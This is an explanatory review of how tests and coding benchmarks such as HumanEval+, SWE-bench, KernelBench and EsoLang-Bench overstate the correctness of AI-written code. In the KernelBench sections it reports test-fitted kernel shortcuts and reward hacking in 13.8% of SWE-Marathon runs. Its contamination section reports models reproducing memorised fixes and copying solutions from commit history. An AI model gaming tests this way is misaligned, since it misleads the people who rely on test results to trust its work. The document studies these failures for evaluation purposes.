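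Static analysis found three violations in the decoders that the functional tests missed. They involved arithmetic that could produce an invalid memory address, which Öztop classes as a critical safety issue. Such a fault can corrupt memory when a message is malformed, even if it causes no visible error on ordinary messages.

The functional test used one ordinary 12-byte message, so ChatGPT's score of three out of three means that its encoders handled that message correctly three times. The prompt set a maximum block size of 254 bytes, but the longest run of non-zero bytes in the message was three. The prompt also required explicit checks of the buffer's capacity, which the pass criterion did not cover with a buffer that was too small. Under DO-178C, each of these two requirements would need its own tests: runs of 253, 254 and 255 non-zero bytes, an empty message, and an output buffer one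 byte short.

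## Benchmark solutions tested again on more inputs

Öztop accepted a routine after testing it on one ordinary message. That is an unusually light test, but published coding benchmarks also judge code by running it on a limited set of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks, each with its own tests. A model writes code for each task, a program runs the tests, and the code counts as correct if it passes all of them. The score is the share of tasks solved, and normally nobody reads the code.

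As with the driving code, passing the tests is little evidence of how a solution handles inputs they leave out. Benchmark tests are rarely a random sample of the inputs the software would receive in use, because their writers chose them by hand or generated them by whatever method was convenient. A pass also depends on the oracle, the check that decides whether an output is correct, which may accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

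### HumanEval with 80 times as many tests

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains 164 short Python tasks. Each gives the model a function's name, its parameters and a description of what the function should do. The benchmark also includes a reference solution and an average of 9.6 tests for each task.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, built a tool called EvalPlus to add more test inputs. For each task, they showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asked it for difficult inputs, which gave them about 30 to start with. A program then made small random changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. The researchers wrote rules for 83 of the tasks, such as "n must be positive", so that the program could discard inputs the task did not allow.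 Finally, they used differential testing, running the model's code and a reference solution on the same inputs and treating the reference solution's output as correct.

The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task, about 80 times as many as the original. The researchers tested 26 models on it, all of them now old. The table shows results for five of them, with one answer per task from each.

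| Model | Passed the original tests | Passed the extended tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% |
| StarCoder 15B | 34.1% | 29.3% |

GPT-4 solved 145 tasks according to the original tests but only 125 according to the extended ones, so about one in seven of the solutions first accepted was wrong. Phind-CodeLlama scored lower than ChatGPT on the original tests but higher on the extended ones.

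One of ChatGPT's solutions passed the original tests despite a fault. The task was to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's code found the common elements and sorted them, but its last line converted the result to a set, a Python type that does not preserve order. In the standard version of Python, a small set of whole numbers below 8 happens to come out in ascending order. The original tests included lists whose common elements were 2 and 3, or 2, 3 and 4, which the code returned in the correct order. One of the new tests used the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs. The correct answer is 1, 6, 8, but the code returns 8, 1, 6.

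The choice of inputs mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues cut the extended tests down to about 16 per task, choosing them partly because they had exposed other models' wrong answers, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. When they kept about 11 tests per task that preserved the branch coverage of the full set, GPT-4 scored 86.0%. Tests chosen for coverage alone therefore missed most of the faults that the full set exposed.

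The study also allows a rough comparison between GPT-4 and human programmers. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 human-written reference solutions and found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled special cases such as an empty list, and three were merely too slow. One function that checks dates rejected 31 December because its writer had left out a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests caught the error. GPT-4's rate of one in seven is not much worse, although the researchers looked for the two sets of faults in different ways.

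*Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) still uses HumanEval+ to compare methods, along with MBPP+, a similar extension of another set of short Python tasks. But the original HumanEval tasks have been public for five years, and current agents work on whole repositories, so a high score on HumanEval+ is now weak evidence of ability.

### Repository patches compared with the human fix

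SWE-bench uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a user's description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch should pass the developers' tests that failed on the old code, without breaking the ones that already passed. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that human reviewers selected in 2024 for clear descriptions and fair tests.

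Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 accepted patches from three leading agents of the time: CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all the projects' test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One of CodeStory's patches changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, and the existing decoder could no longer read the result.

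The researchers then used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. They call this method PatchDiff. It found that 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human fix. They examined 77 of these patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates raised an error about imaginary numbers. The human developer corrected the check so that it recognised imaginary numbers properly. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. It passed the tests, but the library would now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate.

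The 51 cases are undecided because no document states the correct behaviour, as with the stale-data problem in avionics testing. In one case, a CodeStory patch left a saved figure without its drawing surface when a program reloaded it, while the human fix kept the surface available, and the description asked for neither behaviour. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (their abstract gives 6.2). The estimate treats every undecided patch as acceptable, so the true figure could be higher.

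Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, also compared agents' patches with the human fix, using GPT-4o to write the extra tests. They found 36 tasks whose tests were too weak. On the 26 of these that belong to SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 92 of 584 accepted patches, or 15.7%. Across Verified and a smaller subset called SWE-bench Lite, they counted 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had accepted. They found some of these only after repairing the program that reads the test logs, so extra inputs don't account for all 345.

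One task was to make the plotting library Seaborn fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test had gaps in both the x and y columns. The patch from IBM SWE-1.0 removed the gaps from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a gap. Judging by the code, the patch could also fail in a worse way, without raising an error. If x lacked its third value and y its seventh, the lengths would still match, and the function would fit a curve to wrongly paired values.

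Both studies use the human fix as the standard, so neither can measure how often human developers make similar mistakes. They also checked only patches that had passed the tests, so they could not find correct patches that had failed.

### Two hundred and twelve commits in C projects

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, worked with C instead of Python. They chose 212 small changes (187 bug fixes and 25 new functions) from the histories of eight open-source projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Three models received the relevant file and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt at each change. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and two newer ones, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen3-Coder 30B, which are small enough to run on a laptop and did so here. None of the models could compile its code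 or see a test result, though a coding agent would normally do both.

The researchers ran each project's test suite where one existed and the code compiled. Two doctoral students also inspected the patches for all 212 changes, including those that had failed, and traced how the code would handle inputs that should trigger each bug. The published counts allow the test results to be compared with the inspections for the seven projects that had test suites.

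| Model | Patches tested | Passed | Judged correct on inspection | Passed but wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 143 | 124 | 60 | 64 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 117 | 84 | 30 | 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 98 | 77 | 43 | 34 |

The last column assumes that every correct patch passed, so the true numbers may be higher. Even under that assumption, more than half of GPT-4o's passing patches were wrong. GPT-4o wrote 75 patches for FFmpeg. All 56 that were tested passed, but the inspectors accepted only 10 of the 75.

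The main reason is that many of the original changes came without a new test. The suites checked that the rest of the program still worked, so a patch that changed nothing would pass. GPT-4o returned 15 such patches, and Qwen3-Coder returned 47. SWE-bench avoids this problem by requiring at least one test that fails before the fix. The rates here therefore show the risk of relying on a project's ordinary test suite and do not apply to SWE-bench.

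One failed task came from jansson, a library for reading JSON data. The old code released memory and then used it in an error message. The developer fixed this by moving the message above the release, but none of the three models corrected the fault. In another jansson task, the description asked for a function that returned 0 when its argument was of the wrong type. All three models followed the description, while the developer's function returned −1. However, the models' functions did not compile, because each used a name that did not exist in the project.

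A static analyser found 61 issues in the human code, 159 in GPT-4o's and 188 in Ministral's. It found only 53 in Qwen3-Coder's, partly because 44 of that model's patches were empty or incomplete. The comparison favours the human programmers because their code had already passed project review, while the models' code was a first draft.

### GPU kernels and a single kind of input

A GPU kernel is a short program that a graphics processor runs in many parallel threads. In KernelBench, a model has to replace part of a program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a faster kernel that gives the same results. The original code's output counts as correct. The first version of the benchmark ran the kernel and the original code on five sets of random numbers, always in arrays of the same size, and allowed small differences due to rounding.

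*KernelBench* (2025) defends testing each kernel on only five random inputs with an experiment on 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed on all of 100 random inputs, 19 gave wrong values on every input, and none passed on some inputs but failed on others, so five inputs seemed as good as 100. But all 100 inputs had the same size and came from the same distribution, so the experiment showed that more inputs of that kind would add little and did not test how the kernels would behave on different ones.

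*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes tasks on which almost any answer would pass. One task subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns zeros passes every test. It would fail on any input above 2. The researchers used further tests, which o3-mini wrote and they checked by hand, and concluded that KernelBench overestimated the rate of correct kernels by 31%.

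Tests with fixed input sizes miss other faults. Kernels usually divide an array into blocks, and an array of 1,024 numbers divides evenly into eight blocks of 128. With 1,023 numbers, the last block is one short, and a kernel that does not check for this may read or write beyond the end of the array. Tests that use only arrays of 1,024 numbers cannot detect the missing check.

Large values can expose a missing step in softmax, a common operation that raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total. In 32-bit arithmetic, *e*ˣ becomes too large to represent once *x* reaches just under 89. Careful programmers therefore first subtract the largest number in each row from every number in that row. A kernel that omits this step works on inputs between 0 and 1 but produces meaningless output for a row of values in the hundreds.

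Later test systems include such cases. *AutoKernel* (2026) describes a check with eight to ten size configurations, awkward dimensions such as 1,023 and 4,097, and rows of large identical values for softmax. The check also runs each kernel three times on the same input to catch results that depend on the timing of parallel threads. *KernelBenchX* (2026) adds a second input distribution, in which about one number in a thousand is 50 times larger than normal.

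*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports the largest re-test, which covers 2,638 AI-written kernels. Of these, 2,472 passed KernelBench's original check, but 1,487 of those (60%) failed a stricter verifier. Only 14 kernels failed the original check and passed the stricter verifier. A later version of KernelBench allows much smaller rounding differences, but 1,263 kernels still passed it and failed the stricter verifier.

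Not all of these kernels are broken beyond dispute. Of the 1,487, 958 failed a check that involves no rounding allowance. The other 529 failed only where someone had to decide how much error was acceptable, and that decision is difficult. The original check accepts an output if

|output − reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

If a test accepts any output within a fixed error tolerance, a kernel that returns all zeros can pass when the correct values are around 0.001. *MKEvolve* (2026) shows that the rounding error of a single matrix multiplication can vary by many orders of magnitude with the scale of its inputs. A fixed tolerance can therefore be too loose for some inputs and too strict for others.

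### Code fitted to its tests

If a request shows how code will be tested, a model can write code that exploits the details of those tests. In the original KernelBench, the request included the code that generates the test inputs. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) discusses six suspicious kernels and classes four as real shortcuts. One relied on all the test inputs being positive and in effect returned its input unchanged. When the researchers removed the exact sizes and the input distribution from the request, leaving only what a programmer would need to write a correct kernel, all four shortcuts disappeared.

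The other two kernels were written for one array size, which the researchers accepted as a normal technique among human GPU programmers. Whether such code is faulty depends on the requirement. If the surrounding system always supplies 1,024 numbers, a kernel that handles only 1,024 is correct. A kernel that handles only positive numbers would likewise be correct if the requirement guaranteed positive inputs, but testing it only on positive inputs does not establish that guarantee.

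Code can become fitted to its tests without any deliberate shortcut. For *RESOLVE* (2026), researchers asked the model GPT-5.6 Sol for 100 kernels and repeated each request until the code compiled and passed KernelBench's tests. Any fault left in those kernels is one these tests missed. The *RESOLVE* method therefore tests kernels on ten families of inputs, including values that trigger rarely used branches.

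Repeated revision also invalidates the 3/*n* bound, because the code is no longer independent of the tests. If an agent revises its code until the same 1,000 tests pass, the final pass does not show that the failure probability is below 0.003. To show that, the team would need 1,000 new inputs, and could use them for this purpose only once.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program tests each kernel on extreme values and on array sizes outside the benchmark's set, then repeats the check with 16 fresh random seeds before submission. New seeds prevent a kernel from being fitted to particular numbers, but they offer less protection against faults that occur only on kinds of input the check never generates.

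Agents that work for longer have more opportunities to take shortcuts. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks, in which researchers observed reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the intended work) in 13.8% of runs.

KernelBench is still a common source of tasks, but passing its original five-input check is no longer adequate evidence that a kernel is correct. A kernel's score means little unless the report names the version of the check used.

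### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) looked mainly at correct code that had failed the tests, whereas the re-tests above looked for wrong code that had passed. Its researchers selected the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. This share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose tasks that looked difficult, but those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the 500.

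In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task asked for a change to Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so an agent could solve the problem and still fail because it chose another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description did not mention. A SymPy task described one fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

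A low score can therefore understate what a model can do. If the 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer could score no more than about 84%. The best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now rates the older benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

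The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that an automatic screen flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a human researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as flawed. In a separate review of the same tasks, five software developers classed 249 as flawed. The two reviews agreed in 74% of cases, so the judgement that a task is broken is uncertain. In one task, the description called for a single space but the hidden test expected two.

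Flaws in SWE-bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them, because some of its tests are so shallow that incomplete solutions pass. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model scoring 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of flaws, and 482 by the higher. It must therefore have passed at least 56 flawed tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher. On those tasks, it may have guessed an unstated requirement, benefited from a weak test or already known the answer.

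OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation and has not named a replacement. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026, after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history. It replaced the benchmark with Datacurve's DeepSWE.

### Contamination and newly collected tasks

Testing on more inputs cannot detect whether contamination has raised a model's score. If a model has memorised the human fix, its patch will behave like that fix on every input, so differential testing will find no difference. The patch may be entirely correct, but it is poor evidence of how the model would do on a problem whose solution it has never seen.

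SWE-bench tasks are especially likely to appear in training data, since the tasks and their solutions come from public repositories. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they should not have known. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned the problem description and the exact human fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered nearly impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description did not mention, along with the approximate Django version that introduced it.

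These examples show that contamination exists, but not how many points it adds to a score. One way to estimate that is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. Chong and colleagues did this for GPT-4o on FFmpeg, where it succeeded on 7 of 45 changes from before the cutoff (16%) and 3 of 30 from after it (10%). They treat the drop as a sign that models struggle with unseen work, but two more successes after the cutoff would have erased it.

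They also found that familiarity with public code can lead a model to leave bugs unfixed. GPT-4o sometimes cited public code alongside its answers. In 5 of 16 cases, it cited an old version that still contained the bug, and left the bug in place.

Benchmark designers can try to keep solutions out of training data by collecting tasks after the models' cutoff dates, but those tasks become public too and have to be replaced. They can also keep tasks private, but then outsiders can't check them. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* combines private code from start-up companies with public code under licences such as the GPL, on the theory that AI companies would avoid training on it for legal reasons. This seems to have partly worked, since OpenAI's February audit found fewer and milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

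Another method is to change the task so that remembering the original code helps less. EsoLang-Bench does this by using programming languages with very little public code. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, an agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and must write a new one that behaves the same way. The agent has no internet access and no project history. Vetto, a company that has published its own set of such tasks, acknowledges in *ProgramBench Vetted* that models may still have seen the source code in training, because the programs, which include FFmpeg and the database SQLite, are public.

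In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published ranking include an audit trail. It would list known faults in the tasks, requirements that appear only in the tests, and the results of checks for leaked solutions. It would also give a second score on a cleaned subset. A safety engineer would also want to know the distribution from which the test inputs came.

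## Code in programming languages the models have rarely seen

Testing models in languages with very little public code limits contamination. It also shows how models handle unfamiliar tasks, because the language changes while the problems and the inputs to the finished program stay the same.

### Eighty problems in five esoteric languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and hardly ever use for practical work. The problems are divided into four difficulty levels of 20 each. The easiest level includes adding two integers, and the hardest includes finding who remains when people in a circle drop out at a fixed interval (the Josephus problem). Each problem has six tests, and a program must give exactly the right output on all six.

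Sharma and Chopra used counts of public repositories on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, as a stand-in for how often each language appears in training data. They counted repositories using the topic labels that owners can add. Python had 684,596, about 340 times as many as the most common of the five languages and 62,000 times as many as the rarest. Sharma and Chopra add that AI companies have little reason to train models on languages with no commercial use.

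| Language | How it works | Labelled repositories | Problems solved by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight commands act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 5 of 80 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning | 125 | 0 of 80 |
| Befunge-98 | Execution moves in four directions around a grid of characters | 86 | 9 of 80 |
| Unlambda | Programs consist of functions, with no variables | 25 | 1 of 80 |
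| Shakespeare | Programs take the form of a play | 11 | 2 of 80 |

Labels are a rough measure of how common a language is. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, put the number of public Python repositories at 21.5 million, about 31 times the number labelled as Python. Sharma and Chopra assume that labels undercount every language to the same degree. Even if that assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, all five languages are rare, but the counts are a poor guide to differences among them. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, even though it has more labelled repositories than Befunge-98.

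The models were GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. Every request included documentation for the language. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B missed one in each. The best score in the esoteric languages was GPT-5.4's 11.2% in Befunge-98, and the models solved only problems from the easiest level. Adding three worked examples to the request raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

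The best score, 11.2%, came from a procedure that gave the model up to five attempts, with feedback after each one. The feedback template includes the test inputs and the expected and actual outputs, so the tests were not hidden in this condition, although Sharma and Chopra write that the tests never enter the request. Without examples or feedback, the best result was 6.2%, from o4-mini in Befunge-98.

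### Unfamiliar or simply difficult

Sharma and Chopra see the gap as evidence that models generalise poorly beyond the languages in their training data. But these languages are also difficult by design. In Python, `print(2 + 5)` adds two numbers and prints the result. A Brainfuck program that does the same is:

```
++>+++++[<+>-]
++++++++[<++++++>-]<.
```

The symbols `>` and `<` move between memory cells, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and a pair of square brackets repeats the code inside until the current cell is zero. The first line puts 2 in one cell and 5 in the next, then moves the 5 into the first cell one unit at a time, which makes 7. The full stop prints the character whose code number is in the current cell, and the code for the character "7" is 55, so the second line adds 6 eight times before printing.

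Reading the numbers from the input is much harder. The input "999 1" arrives as five characters, and neither 999 nor the answer fits in a cell, which holds at most 255. One of the six tests for the addition problem uses these numbers, and another adds −50 and −25. A programmer has to do the arithmetic digit by digit, as on paper, and keep track of what each cell contains.

Sharma and Chopra reply that difficulty alone does not explain current models' single-digit scores. They point to AI systems that solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and to one that improved on a 56-year-old method of multiplying matrices. Models also remain accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust, they note. They conclude that the results are consistent with scarce training data as the main cause, but concede that they have not proved it. Proving it would take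 a controlled experiment, such as inventing a small language and training models on different amounts of it while keeping its complexity the same.

The mathematical examples are weak support, because a system can solve hard problems and still be bad at keeping track of Brainfuck's memory cells. Rust is a closer comparison, but it is more common than Brainfuck and much easier to write, so it can't show whether rarity or difficulty is the cause either. In describing the benchmark, Sharma and Chopra call the exotic syntax a more important source of difficulty than the lack of training data.

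The only comparison with human programmers is a loose one. One of the researchers wrote solutions to most of the problems using an interpreter (the program that runs the code) and the same documentation the models had. This shows that a person can learn enough from the documentation to solve most of the problems, but it doesn't show how many attempts that took.

### The same problems with an agent's tools

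A follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave the same problems to six coding agents. It left out Unlambda because the language's interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session, keeping its files from one problem to the next. It could run its code on its own test inputs without limit, then submit up to three programs per problem. After each submission, it was told how many of the six hidden tests the program had passed, but not the tests' inputs.

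| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies. It solved 5 Brainfuck problems in the first and 79 in the second, and its Whitespace total rose from 0 to 80, although it had less information about the tests in the second study. The low scores in the first study therefore mostly reflected the test conditions rather than a limit on what the model could do in an unfamiliar language. In that study, it could not try out code on its own inputs or build on earlier work.

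Another possible reason for the Whitespace score of zero is that the models kept adding English introductions and formatting marks to their programs. Under the language's rules, an interpreter should ignore visible characters, but the one used in the first study rejected any program that contained them. Even with an interpreter that followed the rules, these programs might have failed, because the spaces between English words count as instructions.

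The weaker agents still did badly in three of the four languages. All six agents score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python repairs, but their averages here range from 11.3% to 99.7%. A good score on Python repairs therefore does little to predict how well an agent will handle an unfamiliar language, though faults in SWE-bench Verified may also have narrowed the range of scores on it. Two further sessions for each agent and language gave similar results, as did running the two strongest agents in different agent software.

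### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents often wrote a generator, usually in Python, that output the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 program, rather than writing the program directly. Nothing in their instructions suggested this. Asked to add two integers, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program directly, and it failed the hidden tests. The model then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

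An invented example shows why a generator helps. These two Python functions produce the Brainfuck for adding one cell to another:

```
def go(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) if b > a else "<" * (a - b)

def add_into(source, target):
    return ("[" + go(source, target) + "+"
                + go(target, source) + "-]")
```

Calling `add_into(1, 0)` produces `[<+>-]`, the loop in the program above. Calling `add_into(7, 2)` produces the same loop with five arrows in each direction. If the agent later moves a value to another cell, it changes one number and Python recalculates the arrows. In hand-written Brainfuck, the agent would have to find and correct every affected arrow. The agent can also reuse the functions in later problems.

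Sharma and colleagues then banned generators for the two strongest agents. In Brainfuck, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. But the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' access to the command line, so some of the drop may come from losing its other uses, such as running scripts that test code. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it had to write the generator in a different language, solving 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust.

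GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems even under the ban, compared with 5 in the first study. Direct writing therefore improved substantially under the agents' conditions, and generators accounted for most of the remaining gain.

The researchers also tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. Some received written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them. Others received the advice and a small library of working Python functions, such as functions for arithmetic on decimal digits. The library contained no solutions to the benchmark's problems.

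| Agent | Language | Unaided | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone barely helped, but with the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched Claude Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck. Claude Haiku 4.5 could not make use of either, and it did not improve with more test runs, which did help Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment covered only two languages, but a company with its own programming language might gain more from giving an agent tested building blocks than a longer guide.

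Few people could check 24,500 characters of Brainfuck by reading them, so a reviewer of safety-critical software would naturally review the Python generator instead. Under DO-178C, reviewing the generator would be enough only if the developers had qualified it as a tool.

The scores also say little about rare inputs, because each program faced only six tests, which the researchers wrote by hand.

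GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems in the follow-up, so the public set leaves almost no room to measure improvement by newer models. Sharma and Chopra plan to add at least 40 private problems on 1 November 2026 and every six months after that.

### New languages of ordinary difficulty

The languages that companies develop for their own use are rarely as awkward as Brainfuck. Giagnorio and colleagues chose two public languages to resemble them, Gleam and MoonBit, which are recent, general-purpose and similar in many ways to mainstream languages. In July 2025 GitHub held about 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit repositories, compared with 18.7 million for Java. Before March 2024, the latest known training cutoff among the models in the study, there were only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit repositories.

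The researchers translated three sets of short programming tasks into both languages, starting from ChatGPT's drafts and correcting them by hand. Gleam's creator checked a sample of 50 and found no major errors. On the hardest set, of 227 tasks, GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models had one attempt each:

| Languages | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Python and Java | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket | 27–84% |
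| Gleam and MoonBit | 0–1% |

This test comes closer than EsoLang-Bench to separating unfamiliarity from difficulty, because Gleam and MoonBit were not designed to be hard. The near-zero scores support Sharma and Chopra's view that scarce training data matters. But the models had no documentation, and a human programmer who had never seen Gleam would also struggle to write a working program without it. The models are also old, and they could not compile their code and correct it as an agent would.

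Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach models the two languages. The best single technique was further training on the available public code, from 2,159 Gleam and 262 MoonBit repositories, which raised scores on the hardest set to about 15%. This kind of training suits a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Applied to a model that already follows instructions, it can damage that ability. The researchers therefore trained the base model and then added the ability back by arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

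new model = base model trained on the language + (instruction model − original base model)

The difference in brackets is what instruction training changed. The combined model solved more than 25% of the hardest tasks, a large improvement from a small amount of code, but about three out of four programs were still wrong.

Models writing from memory could do almost nothing in Gleam and MoonBit, while the best agents mastered much stranger languages once they had a reference card, an interpreter and a chance to experiment. Companies can usually supply the equivalents for their in-house languages, so the agent results are probably the better guide for current models, but neither study tested an agent on a new language of ordinary difficulty. The studies also did not include Ada, which is common in avionics, its subset SPARK, which supports mathematical proof, or the languages of industrial controllers,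 so their scores can't replace tests in those languages.

A small collection of code used for further training may leave out whole kinds of program. SimSCOOD, an earlier test method, created such gaps on purpose by removing programs from the training data according to their length, syntax or meaning, and then tested the models on the kinds it had removed. Developers at the time commonly trained a separate version of a model for each coding task, and SimSCOOD tested those versions rather than agents. A company that trains a model on its own code could still use the method to find out which omissions matter.

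### Signals inside the model

When good tests are scarce, signals from the model itself could help identify code that is likely to be wrong. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared several such signals. Most require calibration on programs already known to be right or wrong, so the researchers tested whether they still worked on programs from another language or benchmark. These programs differ from the calibration data but may still be familiar to the model.

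Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, each wrote ten solutions per problem. Each model then judged whether each of its own solutions was correct, answering only "Yes" or "No". The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles in Python, and BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks that use libraries. The comparison between languages used 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. The benchmarks' own tests determined which programs were correct. The models were poor judges, with 57% to 74% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting gpt-oss-20b reason before answering raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8% on a sample of 498 programs.

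The simplest sign is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Another comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden state, which is the long list of numbers inside the network just before it answers. A probe may pick up patterns that happen to accompany correct answers in one language and disappear in the next. The researchers therefore also looked for the part of the hidden state that controls the answer. They ran the model on two programs, *s* and *b*, and copied part of the state from the first run into the second:

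*h*(new) = *h*(*b*) + *RR*ᵀ(*h*(*s*) − *h*(*b*))

Here *h* is the hidden state and *R* contains six directions in it. Training adjusted *R* until the second run gave the first run's answer. One method, the value probe, reads only the state's position along these six directions. Another, counterfactual simulation, copies that part of the state into 16 other runs and records how consistently they give the answer.

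The table shows how well each sign separated right verdicts from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Sign | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
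| Probe on the whole hidden state | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
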